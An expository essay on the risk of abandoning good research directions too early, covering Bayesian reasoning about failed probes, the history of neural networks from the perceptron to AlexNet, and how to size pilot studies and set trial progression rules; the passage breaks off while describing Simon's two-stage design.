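# Premature abandonment of research directions that need long investment

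## The decision to stop or continue, and the two ways to get it wrong

Premature abandonment means stopping work on a research idea that would have succeeded if the work had continued. The opposite mistake is to keep funding an idea that will never succeed. Laboratories, companies and funders constantly have to choose between these risks, usually before anyone can know whether the idea will succeed.

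The decision is whether to stop or continue a research direction, which is a line of work with a shared idea and many possible experiments, such as neural networks or mRNA medicines. Nobody can try a whole direction, so people run a probe, a small, cheap test to decide whether the direction deserves more money or time. A "good" direction here means only one that would be worth the money and time it took if somebody carried it through. A false negative is a good direction that fails the probe or that a reviewer turns down, and a false positive is a bad direction that gets through. The sensitivity of a probe is the share of good directions that pass it, usually called power when the probe is a statistical test.

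The labels Type I and Type II error can be confusing here. Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error and a false negative a Type II error, but the economics paper *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) uses Type I for rejecting good projects. Its main point is that requiring more committee votes for approval leads to fewer bad projects being approved but more good ones being rejected. Changing the approval threshold reduces one error while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

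Stopping too early is also harder to notice than continuing too long. A programme that fails late has spent a budget and publicly missed its promises, and critics can point to it for decades. A good direction dropped after a month may leave only a line in a notebook. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development*, describe this problem in drug trials. A treatment that passes a mid-stage trial goes on to a larger one, which can expose a false positive. A treatment that fails is not tested further, so nobody finds out whether the failure was a false negative. They simulated 100 treatments, 25 of them effective, with 50% power at the middle stage and 90% at the last. Testing lost about 15 of the 25 effective treatments and let through practically no ineffective ones. *DARC 2.0*, a paper on software that ranks candidate molecules, notes the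 same problem. A screening campaign counts as a success if it finds some active compounds, and an active compound that the software wrongly excludes goes unnoticed.

This skews the historical record as well as managers' incentives. Most known false negatives are directions that somebody later revived. We therefore cannot tell from a list of famous vindications what share of dropped directions deserved a longer trial.

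### What one failed probe proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact weight of a failure. Let *p* be the chance that the direction is good before the test, *s* the sensitivity of the probe, and *f* the share of bad directions that it wrongly passes. Then

P(good | failed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *p* = 10% and *f* = 10%, then out of 1,000 such directions, 100 are good and 900 are bad. Of the bad ones, 810 fail the probe whatever its sensitivity, so the share of failed directions that are good depends only on how many good ones fail.

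| Sensitivity of the probe | Good directions that fail, of 100 | Chance of being good after a failure | Chance of being good after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 15% | 85 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 90 | 10% | 10% |

If the probe has a sensitivity of 80%, failing it lowers the chance that a direction is good from 10% to 2.4%. If the sensitivity is 15%, the chance falls only to 9.5%. In the bottom row, good and bad directions pass equally often, so the result doesn't help tell them apart and the money spent on the probe is wasted.

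Whether to stop also depends on the stakes. Suppose that continuing requires investing one unit and a good direction would return 20, so the break-even chance of success is 5%. After failing the 80% probe, the direction has an expected return of about half a unit, which is too low to justify continuing. After failing the 15% probe, its expected return is 1.9 units, so it is still worth continuing. If success would return only five units, the direction was not worth pursuing even before anyone ran a probe.

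The quantity *s* can't be measured directly, because that would require a set of directions already known to be good, and no such set exists at the frontier. People have to estimate it by asking how a good direction could have failed this particular test.

### Why a good direction fails

When an experiment shows nothing, the effect may be absent or the apparatus may be unable to detect it. In *Doing Much About Nothing*, Franklin (2004) treats this as a real problem in the practice of physics, using the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for the earth's motion through the ether and found none. A research direction can fail to detect a real effect in at least five different situations, which need different remedies.

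Too little data is the simplest reason researchers wrongly abandon a direction. In a small sample, chance variation can hide a real effect. Repeating the trial helps, because three independent trials with 50% power each will all miss a real effect only one time in eight.

A faulty implementation is harder to spot. John Schulman warns in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that an idea with the potential to work may show "no signs of life" because of one wrong detail in the implementation. Other ideas will fail however hard anyone works on them, and early on the two kinds can look the same.

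A small probe can also mislead because some methods beat their rivals only with more data or computing than it allows, as happened with neural networks before 2012. Running the small experiment ten more times will give the same wrong answer with greater confidence. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of decisions in drug research, distinguishes reliability from predictive validity. A measurement is reliable if repeats agree, and it has predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the order that the final, more expensive test would. A larger sample can improve reliability but cannot supply predictive validity.

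A direction may also lack a complementary technology that other people must build first. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern looks back at the MIT Media Lab's 1980s projects and argues for returning to past failures when forecasts suggest that their time has come. In such cases the probe's result is correct for the present, and the error is treating it as permanent.

Last, a research direction may produce results only after many steps are done correctly. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives the arithmetic. An approach with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 possible combinations. A researcher who can check each step separately needs at most 30 trials. If the steps depend on one another, there may be no signal until several are right at once. A failed experiment may then have tested only 0.1% of the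 possible implementations, so "I tried X and it didn't work" is far too broad a conclusion.

Managers judge a whole research direction by one failed attempt. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of why companies fail to find new uses for existing drugs, describes a "class effect", in which bad results for one drug lower the value people assign to others in its class. The inference is sound if the drugs share the cause of the failure, but often nobody has established that cause.

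### Cheap tests and quick exits

People who worry about false negatives argue that tests requiring little work reject the most valuable ideas. *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives* (Reinhardt, 2022) divides ideas by how much work it takes to assess them. A "lean" idea can be assessed with little more than a spreadsheet and sound assumptions. Reinhardt's example is the reusable rocket, where the engineering was very hard but the path and the benefit were clear. A "fat" idea takes a large amount of work before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Studies of gila monster venom led to the GLP-1 drugs, and research on yogurt cultures led to CRISPR gene editing, but no early spreadsheet would have shown either result. A funder who wants the highest return per dollar will prefer "a thousand false negatives" to one expensive false positive. Reinhardt argues that this preference distorts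 which ideas get support and which ones people choose to pursue. In the table, a lean test applied to a fat idea sits near the bottom row.

A post on the Progress Forum, *Maybe a little bit of naivete is good*, raises a similar worry about X, a laboratory that tries to learn as fast as possible whether a "moonshot" is workable and drops those that are not. Founders of difficult hardware companies told the post's author that they raised money, found the work far harder than expected, and kept going because they had already put in so much. Those who succeeded say they would never have started had they known how hard it would be. These accounts come from founders who succeeded, and many equally stubborn ones must have failed. But a reply to the post cites the economic historian John Nye, who argued in 1991 that such people are "lucky fools" who lose on average by trying, while society gains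 from the few who succeed. If he is right, the best time to quit is different for the person who bears the losses than for a funder who cares about everyone's benefit.

The case for quitting early starts from the low base rate of success. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) reports that the vast majority of business ideas bring no benefit when companies test them in randomised trials, with around nine in ten failing at Netflix and Booking.com. Those ideas are mostly product changes with fast, clear feedback, so the figure is only a rough guide to research, but it makes 10% look like a reasonable starting estimate of an idea's chance of success. In *Fear of the False Negative*, Constable (2012) advises people who start companies: "don't be afraid of false negatives". He would give up a good idea to keep looking for a great one, because anything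 less than great means a long and painful struggle that most people cannot sustain. Even Burt and colleagues, who want more powerful early trials, found that the extra spending could stop being worthwhile when only 10% of the treatments entering the trials were effective.

Researchers who are slow to leave a failing direction can lose years to it. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine-learning researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes entering Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability distributions to represent what a model is uncertain about. At the time, PILCO, a robot-learning method built on such estimates, was the only successful algorithm of its kind. The mathematics attracted him, and he thought that mastering it would let him discover truths few others could reach. After years of working through nearly every technique in the field, he understood "the reasons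 it would never work". PILCO had been more or less a one-off. He felt "lied to, scammed" by senior people who, he thought, must have known. His rule now is to build on what already works and to distrust any direction that demands a lot of mathematics and has promise but no impressive results.

It describes well how a false positive harms the person living through it. It is less convincing as a judgment of the direction, because someone making a false negative, wrongly giving up on a good direction, would also say "never". Advice to build on proven methods would also have kept many people out of neural networks in 2005.

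Steinhardt also favors quitting quickly, but only with an argument that rules out the whole approach, not because a few bad results were discouraging. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had enough data to see it within a couple of weeks. He now tries early to show that an idea cannot work. This standard removes much of the disagreement, because such an argument can be quick to make and still rule out an idea that needs long investment, which a quick experiment cannot do. In Schulman's experience, researchers more often err by switching too soon than by holding on too long. Nobody in this debate has counted how often each error happens, and lessons from web experiments that give results within days may not apply to biology research that takes a decade.

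### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing before the results are in. In the calculation above, it supplies the starting probability. A researcher with good grounds for giving a direction an even chance can still give it an 18% chance after it fails the 80% probe. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several landmark results in deep learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that a "top-down belief" sustains a researcher when experiments contradict it, because the data alone cannot show whether there is a bug or the direction is wrong. His own belief rests on beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain. Garriga-Alonso, however, followed beautiful mathematics into a dead end. *My Research Process*, part of a series by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, suggests why both stories are common. Taste can be learned, but feedback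 on the choice of a project can take months or years, and people generally become confident well before their intuitions are correct. Nanda recommends writing down predictions and checking them.

### Parallel exploration and AI research agents

Parallel exploration means trying many directions at once, each with a small share of the budget. It reduces dependence on any one person's taste, but a smaller share usually means a less sensitive test of each direction, so trying more directions can help or hurt. In drug research, Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the real outcome can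 offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. They hypothesize that a decline in this correlation contributed to the rising cost. Parallel exploration also benefits from variety among researchers. Sutskever expects diminishing returns from many copies of one researcher, since the value comes from people who think differently.

AI research agents, which plan, run and interpret experiments with little or no human help, have made the decision to stop or continue more pressing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents driving research inside the company. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that they produce more than three days of research output for each day of human research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers there often run several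 agents at once, and that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Every experiment that an agent runs and interprets can end in a decision to stop, and a human may never look at it. Somebody has to decide before the agents start whether to use their labour on fifty brief investigations or one thorough one.

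## Neural networks before 2012: what failed, and what was missing

People who argue that researchers should persist cite neural networks more often than any other case. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It learns from examples by changing the weights, so nobody has to program the rules for the task. Researchers built such networks in the late 1950s, mostly dropped them in the 1960s, revived them in the 1980s, drifted away again in the 1990s and returned in large numbers after 2012. They left in the 1960s because nobody knew how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. By the 1990s they knew how, but they left again because they lacked the data and computing power to train a large one.

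### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the best-known early network, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. A grid of light sensors fed intermediate units through fixed connections, and connections with adjustable weights joined those units to the output. An output unit fired when the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, the machine adjusted its weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights solves a task, this procedure finds one in a finite number of steps.

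For some tasks, no setting of a single unit's weights and threshold gives the right outputs. The smallest is "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The unit must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. Adding the weights gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit also fires, wrongly, when both inputs are 1. An extra "hidden" unit solves the problem by detecting when both inputs are 1 and suppressing the output. But the machine then has to learn the hidden unit's weights too, and the trainer knows only what the output should have been, not what the hidden unit should have done.

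*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) used researchers' papers and interviews to show that the people building neural networks understood the difficulty of training the earlier layers well before outsiders attacked their work. In 1962, Rosenblatt published a list of open problems that included how to train these layers. He also sketched a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which passed errors from the output back towards the sensors, but he had no theory of how well it would work.

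Two other American groups met the same obstacle. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group could train one layer of its Madaline network if the other stayed fixed. To train both, Widrow recalled, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, his rule for training a single layer was working very well in antennas that tuned out jamming, so he moved to that kind of work. Engineers later used the rule in telephone modems. At the Stanford Research Institute, the group behind a machine called Minos was running out of money and finding each improvement harder than the last. Around 1966 its members switched to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and built a well-known mobile robot, Shakey. Both groups left for work that succeeded, so it is hard to call their decisions foolish, even though the direction they left was a good one.

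### What the 1969 book proved

IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* gives the popular account, in which a single book, *Perceptrons* (1969) by the MIT researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, triggered the first "AI winter", a long period of low interest and funding.

The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* concern perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. One proof shows that such a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each intermediate unit receives input from only a small part of the picture. Minsky and Papert drew a figure in two pieces that becomes connected if either its left or its right end is altered, but not if both are, which makes it a visual version of the exclusive-or problem. No unit covers both ends, so to classify the single changes correctly, the perceptron must give each one enough weight to push the total over the threshold. Both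 changes together raise the total further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure. He also pointed out that people cannot tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, which was another of the book's tests for perceptrons.

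The dates do not fit the popular story either. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute had left the field about three years before the book was published. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The Office typically gave $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give millions, but Rosenblatt was not promising a large practical payoff. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to show direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed that amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

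Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* did damage neural network research. Its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Papert later wrote that he and Minsky were motivated partly by a belief that neural networks were wasting money and effort. Olazaran concludes that the book completed the field's decline, because people took its proofs about one kind of network to apply to all of them and few researchers remained to object. His witnesses were recalling events from twenty years earlier, some had reputations to protect, and he could not establish exactly when the funding stopped. But they agree that the technical obstacle was that nobody could train networks with several layers. Nils Nilsson, a member of the Minos group, gives this as the main reason for the decline in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*.

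### Backpropagation and the people who stayed

The solution, backpropagation, needed a small change to the units. Early units switched abruptly between 0 and 1, so a slight change in a weight usually had no visible effect and gave no hint about which way to adjust it. If the output rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, calculus gives the effect of every weight on the final error. The network first runs forward and produces an answer. Each output unit, with output *o* and target *t*, then gets an error signal

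*δ* = *o*(1 − *o*)(*t* − *o*)

The signals travel backwards through the same connections. A hidden unit *j* adds up the signals of the units *k* that it feeds, each multiplied by the weight *w* between them:

*δⱼ* = *oⱼ*(1 − *oⱼ*) Σ *δₖwₖⱼ*

Each weight then changes by the product of a small constant called the learning rate, the error signal of the unit it leads to, and the output of the unit it comes from. The hidden unit now has a target of sorts, which Rosenblatt and Widrow had been unable to give it.

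David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, but Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, had essentially the same idea by the early 1970s. By his account, he took it to Marvin Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky found it unpromising. In 1972 a Harvard scientist told him that the method would work but was not important enough for a doctorate. He applied it to political forecasting instead. In 1981 he sought support to use it on neural networks and again failed to get it.

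Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that he remembered the idea but had not thought it practical, because it typically needed 100,000 repetitions and the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert, who was also critical of the method, said that the 1986 experiments were so tiny that anybody could have done them without much funding "even in the 1960s". If Papert was right, this part of the delay came from a false negative that somebody could have avoided with little money.

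The 1986 work came out of research on human cognition. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research were paying Rumelhart, Hinton and Jay McClelland to model it. McClelland says he was "never thinking about building an AI". Neural networks survived partly because they were useful to psychologists whether or not they outperformed other software.

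The field then grew from a few hundred researchers to several thousand by the end of the decade. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, surveyed 720 of them and compared those who had joined before the boom with the rest. The early entrants gave more weight to the subject's intellectual appeal and less to available funding, recognition or the opinions of leading scientists. Nearly 70% had started as students. Among the academics, early entrants planned to stay for more than ten years if progress continued at the same rate, while later entrants planned to stay for two to five.

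These answers are subject to survivorship bias, because the survey went to people who were publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989 and missed those who had loved the subject in 1965 but left. It also asked about persistence in 1990, when persistence had just been rewarded. Intellectual appeal may explain why some people stay in an unpopular field, but people in a hopeless field could give the same answers.

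### From cheque readers to AlexNet

Backpropagation soon proved useful for reading handwritten digits. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, trained networks to do this at Bell Labs, and banks were using them by the mid-1990s. At one point they read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book cited in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. LeCun's networks were convolutional, meaning they searched for the same small patterns across the whole image. They did badly on larger and more complex pictures.

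By then other methods were doing well, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate classes of examples with a boundary that has a clear mathematical justification. Pattern-recognition engineers had good alternatives even earlier. For almost 25 years after the perceptron's troubles, according to 37steps, people who presented work on multilayer networks faced sceptical questions. A student who took Princeton's AI course in 2008, and later wrote about it in Understanding AI, came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

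Canada was one place that kept funding neural network research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) made Hinton a fellow in 1987, and he told CIFAR that the offer was part of why he moved to Canada. Sandusky (2024) recounts in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that the institute agreed in 2004 to a new programme, which Hinton led for ten years and whose early members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Its first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. This is CIFAR's own account, written to celebrate a prize, and Hinton had already worked on neural networks for about a decade before CIFAR began supporting him. But the institute gave scattered researchers a reason to meet when most of their colleagues had lost interest.

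Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks, provided the missing data. She began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, and it grew to 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". She used about 1.4 million of the images, in 1,000 categories, for an annual contest. Entries using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with only slight gains, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

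In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. The correct answer was missing from its top five guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up and 25% for the previous year's winner. The design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it was much larger. His 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia sold to video-game players, hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor.

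A small experiment in 1998 would therefore have accurately measured how well neural networks worked at the time, but would have been a misleading guide to how well they would work later. ImageNet also looked disappointing for two years because nobody had entered a method that could exploit it. One reader of the Understanding AI article commented that the conventional wisdom had been right, because none of the components worked until somebody combined them.

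### Would more money in 1975 have helped?

With more money, backpropagation could have arrived earlier. Werbos needed a salary and a little computer time, and Papert thought the experiments that persuaded people in 1986 could have been run much earlier.

No plausible grant could have produced AlexNet decades earlier. According to Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), microprocessor performance grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. GPUs were at least a hundred times faster again, so one day of AlexNet's training would have taken a single 1980 microprocessor more than 270 years. A rich funder could have bought many processors, but would still have needed the labelled photographs. Li's team took its images from the web and calculated that labelling them with student help would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks cut that to two years.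 Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the Office of Naval Research, similarly thought that a large machine would have been pointless in the 1960s, even with more money.

Hooker argues more broadly that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory, whereas neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications that can run at once. Most of the unusual computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, favoured logic programming, and chips designed for neural networks cost too much without a consumer market. Demand from gamers eventually funded graphics processors (GPUs), which happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor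 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker overstates her case when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. LeCun's cheque readers had several layers, and the real limit was size. She also concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. This makes her theory easy to abuse, since anyone defending a failed method can blame the machines. The explanation is worth considering when someone can name the operation that current machines do badly. Hooker does this for capsule networks, a proposed alternative for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind today's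 language models, because chips built to suit them could lead researchers to neglect other ways of generating text.

Researchers can do more than wait for better machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which also helps create a market for that hardware. Hinton's group did something similar in 2009, when it trained a speech recogniser on Nvidia chips while few others were interested in using them for research.

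This history supports continuing research on a small scale. Between 1970 and 2005, a few groups on ordinary academic funding, one industrial laboratory and a Canadian network of fellows kept neural network skills alive until the necessary chips and photographs became available. A crash programme was not needed. Keeping a direction going at that level costs little, so it can be worth doing even when the odds are poor. But such thin support has risks. Hinton passed through four institutions between 1976 and 1986, and Werbos's method had almost no influence on the field for more than a decade because he had no group around him.

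### Persistence after AlexNet

Hinton held on to the direction that won. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) studied what happened when other machine-learning researchers held on to the specialities they had in 2012. They followed 5,359 people who had published at either of the field's two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, between 2003 and 2012. For each year through 2022, they measured how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. They then compared this score with how the new papers ranked in citations among all papers at the same conference that year. Their statistical model controlled for fixed differences between people, general trends, past performance, and the number and standing of co-authors.

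Before 2013, sticking to old topics made practically no difference to researchers' citation rank. Afterwards, each additional 10 points of similarity to their earlier topics was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points. Persistent researchers lost influence but still published more papers at these conferences. People whose earlier work had ranked highly, and those who kept working with the same collaborators, also tended to fall in citation rank.

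The effect is small, and the full model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. Citations also follow fashion, so a lower rank does not prove that the work was worse. The similarity score does not distinguish good directions from bad ones, and a neural-network researcher who carried on would also count as persistent. Still, the researchers who ranked lower on average were doing what admirers praise Hinton for, and many of them had better recent results to justify it than he had in 2005.

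## Making a pilot study large enough for its failure to mean something

Neural networks before 2012 needed data and machines that did not yet exist, but other good directions fail because researchers test them on too few subjects. The test is often a pilot study, a small version of a planned experiment that funders and researchers use to decide whether to continue. If the pilot finds no effect, they usually abandon the idea. Researchers can calculate before the pilot begins how often a sample of that size will miss a real effect.

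### How many subjects a pilot needs

The calculation needs three quantities. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of six points and a treatment improves them by three, *d* is 0.5. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of getting a positive result when there is no effect. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so the false-negative rate is one minus the power.

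The number of subjects needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance level and *z*₂ on the power, and both come from the normal curve. For a standard two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which gives *n* = 15.7/*d*². *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research* (Leon, Davis and Kraemer, 2011) rounds this to 16/*d*². An effect of 0.3 therefore needs about 175 subjects per group, and an effect half as large needs four times as many.

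In a pilot with only 20 per group, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 0.32 standard deviations, which is more than the true effect. The measured effect has to reach about 0.64 to count as significant, so the pilot misses about 85 of every 100 ideas that work this well. Somewhat larger pilots do little better. Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, calculate 23% power for the same effect with 35 per group, a size other statisticians had suggested for estimating the standard deviation.

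### Losses along a chain of gates

Most projects have to pass several gates, and their pass rates multiply. If five gates each pass 80% of good projects, 33% (0.8⁵) get through all of them. For 80% to get through all five, each gate would have to pass nearly 96%. These figures assume that errors at different gates are independent. If all five gates rejected the same good projects, 80% would survive.

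One underpowered stage of testing can eliminate many treatments that work. In the drug-trial simulation by Burt and colleagues, raising the power of the middle stage from 50% to 80% increased the number of effective treatments that survived testing from about 10 of 25 to 16. The most profitable policy they found combined 95% power with a lenient significance level of 20%, and 19 survived. More ineffective treatments then reached the final stage, but its stricter trials removed nearly all of them. Simulated profit rose by 77% over the usual policy, assuming each success earned $2.5 billion.

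### Why a pilot's effect size misleads

Researchers also use a pilot's measured effect to decide how large the main study should be. *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues, 2006) warned that this most often leads researchers to abandon studies worth doing and to make the studies they do run too small.

Both errors appear in the example with 20 per group. Most pilots of the good idea underestimate its effect or fail to reach significance, so researchers drop the idea. A pilot that does reach significance must have measured an effect of at least 0.64, more than twice the true effect of 0.3. A researcher who believes that number will plan a main study with about 39 subjects per group, which has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the true effect. At most about 4% of such ideas would pass both studies.

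Leon and colleagues show that a small pilot gives a very imprecise estimate of a treatment's effect. With 18 per group and a measured effect of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.17 to 1.17. The treatment could be slightly harmful or extremely beneficial. They recommend planning the main study around the smallest difference that clinicians would care about. On the depression scale above, detecting a three-point improvement requires 64 patients per group, and detecting a 1.2-point improvement requires 393. A pilot cannot determine which difference to plan for, because that depends on a judgment about what matters to patients.

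### Pilots that only test feasibility

One response is to stop using small pilots to test whether a treatment works. In *Pilot Studies*, NCCIH, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, advises researchers to ask "Can I do this?" instead. A small pilot can show whether patients enrol, stay and follow the treatment. A reasonable benchmark might be that at least 70% of participants attend eight of twelve sessions. This keeps researchers from abandoning a good treatment because of a weak test, when they may not yet know how to deliver it properly. The drawback is that a useless treatment goes on to a full trial whenever the practical arrangements work.

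Feasibility tests produce false negatives too. Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024), in *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, point out that any rule for deciding whether to go ahead after a pilot is mathematically a hypothesis test. Suppose a pilot has 15 participants and the trial goes ahead only if more than nine follow the treatment. If 70% of all patients would follow it, the rule stops the trial 28% of the time. The pilot needs 53 participants to cut that error to 10% while letting the trial go ahead no more than 5% of the time when only half of patients would follow the treatment.

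Many trials use graded criteria, with a "pause" between "stop" and "go". After a borderline result, researchers look at other evidence or fix a problem, for instance by telephoning patients who did not return postal questionnaires. But they can still make the wrong decision after a pause, and Wilson, Hudson and Brown found that graded designs generally need larger pilots than simple stop/go rules. A larger pilot makes sense when researchers can do something useful during the pause.

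### Making early gates more lenient

Accepting weaker evidence can also let a small pilot pass more good ideas. In *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials*, Lee, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) recommend considering significance levels other than 5% in pilots, and some researchers have proposed levels as high as 25%. The table applies several rules to an idea with a true effect of 0.3. Its last column uses Bayes' rule and assumes that 10% of the ideas tested are good and the rest have no effect.

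| Rule for passing | Subjects per group | Good ideas that pass | Useless ideas that pass | Chance of being good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit, standard 5% test | 20 | 15% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Significant benefit, one-sided 25% test | 20 | 61% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Any measured benefit | 20 | 83% | 50% | 3.7% |
| Significant benefit, one-sided 25% test | 52 | 80% | 25% | 2.9% |
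| Significant benefit, standard 5% test | 175 | 80% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

With the same 20 subjects per group, no longer requiring statistical significance makes a failure much more informative. It also makes a pass less informative, so this works only if a stronger test follows. Several lenient tests in a row can still remove almost all bad projects. For example, five independent tests that each pass 95% of good projects and 20% of bad ones would together pass 77% of the good projects and 0.03% of the bad ones.

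OK-Diabetes was a pilot of a programme to help adults with learning disabilities manage their diabetes. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the best compromise was a pilot with 41 patients per group, a significance level of 39% and 89% power, followed by a full trial with 146 per group. With this design, 77% of treatments with the target effect would pass both stages, as would 1.6% of useless ones. Leaving the effectiveness test out of the pilot was worse by the equivalent of recruiting 66 extra patients.

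That result argues against feasibility-only pilots, but it depends on hypothetical costs and on the pilot measuring the same effect as the full trial. Researchers often change a treatment after the pilot, which can change its effect. When Wilson and colleagues lowered the correlation between the true effects in the two stages to about 0.6, the best pilot hardly tested effectiveness. If a pilot measures something only loosely related to the final outcome, its results should rarely be grounds for stopping a project, however large the pilot is.

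### Using confidence intervals to decide

Researchers can use a confidence interval to check whether the data rule out a worthwhile effect. They choose the smallest worthwhile effect in advance and stop only if the upper end of the interval falls below it. *Multipoint Pacing versus conventional ICD in Patients with a Narrow QRS complex*, the plan for a pilot of a heart device, applies this logic to its sample size. The researchers planned to enroll enough patients that, if the measured difference were zero, a one-sided 90% confidence interval would exclude the effect they hoped to find.

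Suppose researchers drop an idea when the one-sided 90% upper confidence limit on its effect is below 0.3 standard deviations. That limit falls below the true value 10% of the time, so they will wrongly drop 10% of ideas whose true effect is exactly 0.3, however small the pilot is. A larger pilot lets them drop more of the ideas that have no effect. They would drop about half of these with 37 subjects per group, and 37% with 20.

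Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, objects that a smaller pilot has a wider interval, which makes a main trial easier to justify. That is true, and a funder who can afford few main trials should insist on a larger pilot. But for someone worried about abandoning good directions, continuing when little is known is an advantage. If the whole interval must instead lie above the worthwhile effect, a small pilot will almost never pass.

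### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers often test a drug without a comparison group and count the patients whose tumours shrink. A design that Richard Simon published in 1989 lets them stop partway if few patients respond. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*, describe the design for a drug considered uninteresting if 10% of patients respond and promising if 30% do. The researchers treat ten patients and stop if no more than one responds. Otherwise they continue to 29 patients in total and recommend further study if at least six of the 29 respond.

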